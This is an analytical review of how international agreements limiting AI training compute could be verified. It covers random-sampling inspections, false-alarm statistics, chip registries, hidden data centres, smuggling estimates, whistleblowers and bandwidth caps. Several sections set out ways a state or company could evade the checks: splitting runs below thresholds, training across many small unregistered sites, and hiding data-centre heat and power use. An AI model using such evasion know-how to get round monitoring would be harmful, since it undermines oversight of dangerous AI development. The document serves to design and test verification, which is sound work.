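The 90 per cent detection probability applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. Only later snapshots do, and a run that stops just after passing the limit leaves hardly any, so Shavit calculates the odds for a run that continues for at least another H operations. Under the inspection schedule in the PaLM example, the probability of detection would be roughly 68 per cent for a run that stopped at one and a half times the limit, and only about 21 per cent for one that stopped at 1.1 times the limit.

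The remedy is to set the legal limit at half the size that worries the Verifier. To be reasonably sure of catching every run of 10^26 FLOPs, the rule would have to apply from 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the Verifier would need about twice as many inspections. The rule would also cover companies whose models fall between the two figures, though it isn't meant for them. Shavit thinks the gap may matter little, because a model's performance improves slowly with extra compute.

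Collusion between Provers is a bigger problem, because the formula applies only when all the chips in a forbidden run have the same owner. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, split the PaLM-sized run equally, using about eight chips each. A Verifier that makes the usual 2,980 inspections at only one of the companies has a 21 per cent chance of finding anything.

Shavit solves this by treating all Provers as one and sampling from their combined chips. For the ten companies, this raises the number of inspections from 2,980 to 29,800. For the whole world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOPs. Catching that run with 90 per cent probability within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in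 2021. The estimate leaves out the agency's other staff, but it suggests that monitoring the largest runs is feasible. Runs a tenth the size would need ten times as many inspectors.

Everything so far depends on C being right, which requires a reliable chip registry. The chips also have to log what they do, and Shavit concedes that some would be exempt at first, because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover has agreed to let the Verifier monitor.

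### What a clean sample shows

When a Prover passes every random check, the Verifier can estimate an upper limit on the share of items that break the rule. If that share is v, the chance that n random checks all miss a violation is (1 − v)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for v gives a limit of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean checks, the Verifier can therefore be 95 per cent confident that violations make up no more than about 0.1 per cent of all items. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and about 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

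This rule does not depend on the size of the fleet, and Cankaya considers that one of the main attractions of sampling. He gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. The Prover shows that a sample of the answers is genuine with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Each proof takes a chip more than 13 minutes to compute for a fairly small model, so 100 chips can produce only about 11,000 a day, or one for every 1.6 million requests. A day without a failed proof still shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

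But a small percentage of a large fleet can still be a lot of computing. In this example, 0.028 per cent is almost 5 million requests a day. For training, the harm depends on the size of the forbidden run, not its share of the total. A tenth of a per cent of 100,000 chips is 100 chips, which could train a PaLM-sized model in ten months. The same share of 10 million chips is 10,000 chips, which at full speed would perform more than 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, three times the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. That is why the figures in Shavit's table rise with the number of chips while Cankaya's do not. Under a rule with a fixed limit in FLOPs, 3,000 clean checks give less assurance each year as the stock of chips grows.

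The rule also assumes that a check never overlooks a violation. If checks miss half of the violations they examine, 3,000 clean results put the limit at 0.2 per cent.

Sampling is much less effective against small changes to an otherwise permitted run. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who replays 10 steps out of 200 has a 5 per cent chance of picking an altered step if there is only one, about 23 per cent if there are five, and about 41 per cent if there are ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking a single altered step, the auditor would have to replay 180 of the 200, which takes almost as much computation as repeating the whole run. A few steps might be enough to break a rule about what a model learns, so the Verifier would do better to enforce such rules by testing the finished model.

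### What an alarm proves

Random sampling can rely on few checks because it assumes that one catch is enough. Cankaya states this idea most strongly and also describes its main weakness, which he calls the attribution problem. A hash may fail to match because the Prover cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or because the checking software misjudged an unusual case, and the mismatch looks the same each time. A Verifier that treats every fault as a deliberate violation will soon wreck the agreement, and Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning. But if the Verifier readily accepts technical excuses, cheaters can use them too, and the threat of exposure deters them much less.

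A single alarm may be weak evidence of a violation when violations are rare. Suppose that one record in 10,000 conceals a violation, and that a detector flags 99.9 per cent of violations and 0.1 per cent of honest records. Among a million records, the detector flags practically all of the 100 violations, but also about 1,000 honest records. Even with a detector this accurate, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, so a Prover accused because of one alarm would usually be innocent.

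Commenters on Cankaya's paper pressed this point, especially about inspector agents, AI programs that would read the sampled records and judge whether a use was permitted. One expected these programs to raise so many false alarms that a cheating Prover could persuade the Verifier to ignore them. Another argued that such a Prover would not have to avoid the samples. It could hide its violations among the false alarms, which would gradually lead the Verifier to dismiss anomalies.

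Cankaya's paper calls for extensive testing to learn what false alarms the system typically produces and why. It also says that the parties must agree beforehand on a procedure in which the Prover discloses more and more information until the investigators can attribute the alarm to technical error or malice. The paper does not specify the steps, and Cankaya regards them as partly a political question. The second commenter objected that the detector's false alarm rate limits what any later procedure can establish.

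This is too pessimistic if the later steps use different evidence. Suppose a second check is as accurate as the one in the example, and its errors are unrelated to the first check's. About 100 violations would fail both checks, but only one honest record would, so 99 per cent of double alarms would be genuine. The commenter is right where both checks share a weakness. If a bug in the replay software causes the first mismatch, running the same software again will produce another, and the second alarm adds no evidence. An investigation should therefore use a different kind of evidence at each stage, for example replay on one machine, then replay on another make of machine, then a physical inspection of the chips.

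Some alarms are also more ambiguous than others. In Cankaya's design, a Prover fails the check outright if it cannot produce a requested record or if the record does not match its hash. This rule is defensible even though Cankaya notes that a hash can fail by accident. The Prover can protect itself against accidents by keeping several copies, and accepting lost records as an excuse would help cheaters too much. A replay that gives the wrong result is more ambiguous and leads to an investigation. So does a disagreement between the two sides' checking computers, since either computer might be at fault.

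Some investigations will not find a cause, and requiring a verdict of error or malice in those cases would produce guesses. The parties could instead agree on how many unexplained alarms a Prover may have before the burden of proof shifts to it. Suppose testing shows that an honest data centre has an average of four a month, occurring at random, and the agreement sets the threshold at ten. An honest Prover would reach ten in fewer than one month in a hundred. A cheater whose violations added an average of three alarms a month would reach it in about one month in six, with an 89 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in a year. A cheater could therefore hide some violations among false alarms, but only on a limited scale. About one honest Prover in eleven would also reach the threshold within a year, so reaching it should lead to closer inspection and not directly to sanctions.

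### A detector that listens to the power supply

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provides some of the first measurements of how often a detector for hidden training raises false alarms. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during permitted work, in this case idling and inference. The model needed no examples of forbidden training because it raises an alarm at anything that does not resemble the declared work.

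The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. In a further test, where training alternated with declared inference on the same chip, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. These results are much more encouraging than the earlier finding of Kimpson, Baker and Graham about power readings, but the Prover in that earlier study was much less constrained. The new study tested a fixed set of disguises, and a determined state might think of others.

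The method depends on the recording of permitted work from which the monitor learns. If the recording is incomplete, the failure is obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm over declared work, so everything appears to be in order. The Verifier would have to confirm what the chip was doing during the recording by some other means, such as replaying the work.

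One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If a Verifier monitored 100,000 chips separately and each set off alarms at that rate, there would be about 11,000 alarms an hour, or more than 270,000 a day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually. However, this estimate is extrapolated from a single alarm, which is too little data to estimate a rate precisely. By standard statistical limits, the rate could be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour.

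A Verifier could handle many of these false alarms by looking for groups of alarms. At 11,000 an hour, the whole fleet would produce about ten false alarms in any three seconds, scattered among unrelated chips. A forbidden run on 1,000 chips would set off hundreds at nearly the same time. The Verifier could easily tell the two apart unless the false alarms also came in groups, as they might after a software update that changed how every chip draws power. Kimpson's monitor would be most useful as an inexpensive way to choose which chips to examine further by replay or physical inspection.

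### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect measurements, someone has to choose p, decide how large a run is worth catching, and set the number of false alarms that both sides can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven.

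Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a seismologist's calculation. Inspections also gave the other side an opportunity to spy. The two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well, and the talks did not produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

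Technical facts limited the argument but left much of it open to politics. Instruments could detect only explosions above a certain size, and scientists could measure the rate of false alarms. Daley describes a dispute over whether a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that was caught.

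Governments could have the same argument over Shavit's formula. One may accept 2,980 inspections a year and a 90 per cent chance of catching a PaLM-sized run. Its rival may insist on 99.9 per cent, which takes three times as many inspections, or on catching runs a tenth of the size. The formula gives how many inspections each demand requires, but it can't settle which demand is reasonable. The deterrence condition narrows the choice only if the parties agree on what a cheater stands to gain and lose, and governments will disagree about that too. Daley warns that the political advantage lies with whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

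Daley proposes that negotiators test the equipment together before their positions become fixed, agreeing on threat models in advance, having the results independently repeated, and publishing ranges of uncertainty. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI negotiators cannot wait that long and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises. Kimpson's single alarm leaves much for such tests to establish. Testing several hundred hours of ordinary work on many different chips would give negotiators a far better idea of how many false alarms they would have to accept.

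## Undeclared chips and hidden data centres

Random inspection works only if the list of the Prover's chips is complete. Chips missing from the list can't be selected, so the Verifier won't find a training run on them however many inspections it makes. More accurate replay doesn't help either, because the Prover never submits a record of the run. The Prover can therefore pass every check with honest records while it trains a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Evidence of such a run has to come from outside the declared data centres.

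### Four claims and the weakest of them

Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's task into four subgoals, each a claim to verify. If all four claims are true, the Prover cannot have used large-scale compute to break the rule.

| What the Verifier must establish | What a dishonest Prover might do | Equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is as claimed | Declare a harmless run and carry out another | A loan in the books is fictitious |
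| Declared work complies with the rule | Truthfully declare a model that lacks a required approval, and hope nobody notices | A real loan exceeds the lending limit |
| Known data centres are fully accounted for | Do extra, unreported work on declared chips | The branch makes loans that are not in the books |
| No hidden data centres exist | Train on chips the Verifier doesn't know about | There is a secret branch |

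The last subgoal also covers large numbers of chips scattered over many places, and an undeclared cluster in a back room of a known data centre.

A Prover needs only one way round the rule, and a rational Prover will violate the subgoal where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that the regime's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. Suppose the Verifier would detect a violation of any of the first three subgoals 95 per cent of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 15 per cent of the time. The overall detection probability is then about 15 per cent, and a Prover that would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught will cheat. Raising the first three figures to 99 per cent would cost a great deal and would not change the Prover's decision.

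Baker and colleagues point out that this is an approximation. It ignores costs, and a Prover might accept a higher risk of detection in a declared data centre because a secret one is too expensive. It also ignores small violations at several points that add up to a large one. Suppose the Verifier has a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre big enough for the whole forbidden run, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding one half that size. If the Prover does the other half of the work through unreported use of declared chips, also with a 10 per cent risk of detection, and the two risks are independent, its total risk falls from 50 to 19 per cent. As a safety margin, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier test each subgoal against half the compute that the rule as a whole allows.

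### Following the chips from the factory

Most proposals focus on finding chips rather than data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so there may be no single large building to find. They add that chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can monitor.

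The Verifier first has to locate every chip, by monitoring the factories and counting the chips already in use, and then make sure that none disappears. A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors visit a random sample to confirm the entries. Baker and colleagues would continue these checks until each chip is destroyed, because a Prover could otherwise report working chips as scrap. If inspectors find every chip in the sample, the Verifier can put a limit on the share of registered chips that could be missing. It learns nothing about chips that were never registered, so the count has to begin at the factory.

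Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm a location. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leaves. This could start immediately, but it requires access to the building. Alternatively, the chip can prove its location remotely by answering signed messages from servers around the world. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 600 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can have another machine answer from the approved location while the chip works elsewhere. The Verifier would therefore need tamper-resistant chips or occasional visits to check that the chip is there.

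In August 2025, OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* relayed reports that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, so the method can confirm a suspicion but cannot account for a country's chips.

Baker and colleagues also consider chips that refuse to run forbidden work or that stop working unless the Verifier regularly renews a licence. A stolen chip would soon be useless even if the Verifier never found it. But engineers have not yet shown that such a lock can withstand an owner with a well-equipped laboratory, and a rival that can withhold licences could use that power as a weapon. Chips already in use would have to be replaced or put in locked enclosures.

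### How many chips are already missing

US export controls have provided a rough test of how well governments keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

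Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, but it supports Epoch AI's figure less than it seems to, because it and Epoch AI's second method build on the same earlier study.

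The greatest uncertainty is how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all chip smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, it bases this assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to news reports cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at its sites. A registry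 should reveal this kind of discrepancy, but the discrepancy does not show where the other 50,000 chips are. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched public trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case.

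These figures show how much can get past a government that relies mainly on exporters' paperwork and criminal investigations, and how late detection can come. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments, but by then the chips have been in use for months. The figures don't measure how much a state could hide under a verification agreement, because China has not agreed to help the United States find smuggled chips, and a smuggled chip may be in an ordinary Chinese data centre that inspectors would see on their first visit.

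### Looking for the building

If chips go missing, the Verifier can still search for where they are running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need up to 140 megawatts, excluding cooling, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose using infrared satellites to detect the heat and power grid data to detect the electricity use. Customs and bank records might reveal purchases of chips and cooling equipment.

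All of these methods have limits. A Prover can build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or place the data centre at a power station, where its power consumption attracts less attention. It can pay through shell companies. It can also divide the chips among small sites that look like ordinary industrial buildings. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, financial audits and searches of suspect sites as supplements that can't show by themselves that no hidden data centre exists. They are still useful because evading them creates other risks. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and employees of any company the Prover hires might reveal the project.

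Public information is a poor starting point for finding undeclared data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 large AI systems from public sources and estimates that the list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Most of the rest is probably missing only because companies have little reason to publish details of their equipment. But without compulsory declarations, a Verifier could not tell an unpublicised data centre from a forbidden one.

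Intelligence agencies can go further. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work, and IFP recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation. In one possible example, Fortune (2026) describes a news report, based on a US official, that the United States believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If this was correct, intelligence found the data centre after export controls had failed to stop the chips. However, an agency may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing its source, and other governments then have to take its word.

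### What insiders know

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians, builders and managers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited with GPT-4, 529 with Llama 3 and 1,254 with the first Gemini models. If each of 300 insiders had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 insiders. If intimidation reduced each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report from a group of 300 would fall to 26 per cent.

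A Prover will therefore keep the group small and choose people for their loyalty. This becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training these systems to refuse covert work and report it. The Prover could remove that training, but the people who did so would be potential whistleblowers themselves.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They found that programmes are likely to work better if they pay and protect whistleblowers. The study can't show how many witnesses stayed silent, because it includes only people who came forward. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

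That programme depends on a government that wants to hear from whistleblowers and can fine the company. An engineer who exposes a state's own secret project risks prison, and there may be no fine to fund a reward. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and the Verifier, so that attending one does not raise suspicion. The Verifier could also ask staff a narrow list of agreed questions and look for contradictions between their answers. Better lie detectors would make these interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

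Most of these methods need little new technology and could begin soon. They can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because tampering with chips or a registry also requires people. But nobody has good evidence of how often they would uncover a well-guarded project, so assigning them a high detection probability would be unwise.

### The estimate in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, tries to quantify what a state could hide. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, an approach called Plan A. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can audit.

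The forecasters assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments carry out their plans competently. They estimate with 80 per cent confidence that China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Alexander, who worked on the scenario, uses 1.5 per cent, just above this range.

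In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If 0.1 per cent of that were hidden, it would amount to 200,000 H100s, which at full speed would perform 10^26 FLOPs in about six days. At 1.4 per cent, the hidden stock would be 2.8 million, and the same work would take about ten hours. Even the optimistic figure is therefore too high to enforce a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOPs. Plan A instead aims to keep any secret project too far behind to matter.

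Its model of covert projects relies mainly on their lack of compute. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. Monitoring would also make it hard for the project to use the best legal AI systems for its research. The team gives such a project about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal itself around a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

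These are forecasters' judgements, and members of the team disagreed about the covert projects. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumption of competent enforcement. Smuggled chips already make up about 3 per cent of world compute by Epoch AI's central estimate, twice the pessimistic end of Plan A's range, so Plan A depends on tracing many of those chips and guarding new ones far better. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan requires declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's compute within roughly three years, although many of the systems needed do not exist. An error of just 1 per cent in the estimate of total production could also lead the Verifier to overlook 2 million H100-equivalents or accuse an honest Prover of hiding them.

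### When the government is part of the scheme

A government hiding a data centre from a foreign Verifier controls the customs officers, tax inspectors and electricity supplier that a company would have to deceive. It can order its chip factories to under-report their output, exempt a site from the usual paperwork, and imprison anyone who talks. If it has its own chip industry, as China does, the hidden chips need not cross a border or appear in a foreign company's sales records.

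Cankaya acknowledges that his design for checking AI chips between rival states does not cover facilities that a government and its companies might build in secret. This is a reasonable division of work, since network taps can only monitor cables that the Verifier knows about. But under the weakest-point argument, even a perfect version of his system would deter a state only as well as the separate search for hidden facilities does.

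The remedy is to rely on evidence that the suspected government does not control, such as foreign satellite images, foreign intelligence and reports from employees who have left the country. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip factories to establish how much they produce, and Plan A would station auditors there permanently. A state could still build a secret factory, but that would be a far larger undertaking than hiding finished chips. Chips are hardest to track before an agreement takes effect, when a state can set them aside without auditors present. Negotiators therefore have a reason to start recording production years before they expect to sign an agreement.

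### How small a hidden stock can be

These estimates matter only in relation to the compute that a dangerous model requires, which falls as researchers find more efficient training methods. Suppose a forbidden model needs 30 times the compute that a hidden project can supply in a reasonable time. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the hidden stock will be large enough after about three years, even if the Prover never obtains another chip. If training becomes only 1.5 times as efficient every year, it will take more than eight years.

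Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given level of AI capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Alexander warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, agreements between distrustful states become impossible, because anyone might be hiding enough hardware to train one.

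Plan A responds by restricting research into better methods while allowing the number of monitored chips to grow, because a discovery can leak to a secret project but a chip in a guarded building cannot. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* replied that somebody would probably still discover a method efficient enough for modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the publication of AI research. Another participant noted that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. A third thought that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on having a lot of compute, which would make such a discovery unlikely in a small laboratory. The danger from hidden chips depends mainly on whether this third view is right, which no one has settled. A stock of 0.1 per cent may remain harmless for a decade or more if it is, but otherwise one publication could make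 every hidden stock dangerous at once, too late for better chip tracking to help.

A hidden project may not have to do all the computation itself. It could start from a copy of a permitted model and add a shorter round of training, or train on data that declared chips produced during apparently ordinary use. The Verifier can make this harder by controlling which weights and how much data leave the declared data centres, so monitoring declared chips still helps limit what hidden chips can achieve.

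## Declared chips used outside the rule

A Prover with no secret data centre can still get a forbidden result if the rule doesn't count the work involved. It can keep each cluster or training run below the rule's size threshold, present training as inference or other permitted work, or move work to a category or outside supplier that the count leaves out.

Deterrence depends partly on whether the Prover has to lie. A Prover caught making a false declaration has little defence, but one that kept to the wording of the rule may have committed no violation that an inspector can report.

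| Type of circumvention | Equivalent at the bank | Does it require lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Work kept below a size threshold | The manager splits a large loan into several that are too small for head office to review | Not if the rule counts each part separately. If the rule adds the parts together, the Prover has to hide the connection between them |
| Training presented as inference or other permitted work | A loan appears in the books as an office expense | Usually, because the declaration is false. It does not if the rule's definition of inference is loose enough to include the work |
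| Work moved to a category or supplier outside the count | A friendly firm makes the loan on the manager's behalf | Often not. Staff may sincerely classify borderline work in the company's favour |

### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. In finance, structuring means breaking a large transaction into amounts too small for a bank to report. Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do.

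A company can split training into stages as well as between machines. Suppose a rule applies from 10^25 FLOPs, and a company uses 9 × 10^24 to train a model and later another 2 × 10^24 to improve it. The total is over the threshold but neither stage is, so the rule doesn't apply if it counts them separately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four gaps of this kind in existing laws, any of which a company can use without making a false statement: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference.

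Ambiguity about what to count makes the problem worse. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, partly to make it harder for companies to manipulate the figures. One fix is to count all the compute that went into a model, including any earlier model it was built on. The company would then need records for models it did not train, and their developers may be unwilling to share them.

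### Many small clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, proposed an international agreement in 2025 to halt the development of superhuman AI until developers can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs and require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The registration threshold looks strict enough, since 16 H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

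The drafters also had to define when separate machines count as one cluster. Their definition covered chips on the same site, chips whose machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, and chips networked to work on the same task. Almost no internet connection outside a data centre is that fast, and developers generally considered ordinary connections much too slow for training.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in this definition. Training one model across many small sites was already forbidden, because the sites would be working on the same task, but the ban would be hard to enforce. A Prover could spread thousands of its chips over sites that were each too small to register. It would not have to lie until inspectors found a site, and then it could deny that the site was part of anything larger.

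The gap exists because training no longer needs such fast connections. When developers train several copies of a model at once, the copies normally combine their weight updates after every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo lets each copy train separately for many steps before the copies combine their updates, and compression reduces the data they send. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such runs over connections of 100 megabits per second, 1/250 of the limit in MIRI's definition.

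Training this way is inefficient. Copies of the model that train alone drift apart. Rahman compares them to walkers descending two parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

| Threshold in FLOPs | Where it appears | Cost of enough hardware in unregistered clusters | Efficient, centralised training that would give an equally good model |
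|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed agreement | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The simulated run in the first row slightly overshoots its threshold, which makes the last figure higher than the first. Costs rise steeply with the threshold, so low thresholds are much easier to avoid than high ones. At 10^26 FLOPs, a developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model no better than one from an ordinary run about a fifth of the size.

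These figures go far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published distributed run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, trained a 72-billion-weight model with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Rahman's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies, and the simulator extrapolates them to up to 250 times as many. Rahman is confident that distributed runs can cross the thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOPs.

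MIRI proposes making owners register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their computing speed, so a site could stay below the old limit and still hold a large model. Under this rule, the largest model that fits on one unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality.

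MIRI's summary, published in April 2026, says that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and closes the loophole. The full study, published in May, puts the extra cost at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOPs and says that evasion remains possible but becomes more expensive and complex. The study's more cautious description fits the evidence better.

The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because each one could be exposed. Suppose each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure during the run. The chance that at least one is exposed is 63 per cent with 100 sites and over 99 per cent with 500. But a run just above 10^24 FLOPs needs only a few sites, and with five the chance is about 5 per cent. The memory limit therefore does little to enforce the low threshold in MIRI's proposal.

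To detect runs spread over small sites, MIRI relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites, the same methods used to find hidden data centres. Evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman adds that inspectors should visit the suspected sites at the same time, because runs that use newer training methods can continue after losing some of their machines. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because encryption hides the content and the volume is low enough to disguise.

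Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups. He rates none of the study's six countermeasures above medium effectiveness against a state, which can silence the people who would report it.

### Limits on data links

In a large registered cluster, the Verifier must distinguish training from permitted work. *Executive summary*, an outside summary of Plan A, says that the plan begins with a worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by inference-only verification, which checks that monitored chips run approved, finished models and train nothing. A Prover that trained a model on these chips would have to lie about it.

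Plan A would physically remove the fast network that racks (cabinets of connected chips) use to exchange weight updates. Racks exchange these updates constantly during training, but during inference each rack can receive requests and send back answers without exchanging much data with other racks. The network for requests and answers would remain, and it can carry a large update in seconds, so the Verifier would have to limit its speed too.

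Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes per second for each rack. An update to a model with a trillion weights is a trillion bytes at one byte per weight, so sending it would take 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A training step normally takes around ten seconds, so exchanging a full update after every step would make training about ten thousand times slower.

Inference could continue almost as before. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of 72 chips serving a large language model needs about 1.4 MB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s would lengthen the same update to almost 12 days. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 0.1 MB/s for racks that handle only text, at which the update would take 116 days.

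A cheater would use low-communication training instead, which is much less affected. In the Covenant-72B run, copies of the model exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. For a model with a trillion weights stored at four bytes each, the compressed update would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. The 30 steps between updates would take only five minutes at ten seconds each, so training would run about ten times slower than normal, or about ninety times slower at 1 MB/s.

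This estimate is rough and based on little evidence. Covenant-72B is about one-fourteenth the size of the model in the example. Its training used about 20 copies of the model, whereas a large data centre would need thousands, and its developers did not compare it with an identical model trained in the usual way. The real slowdown could be worse, because more copies drift further apart, but better methods could reduce it.

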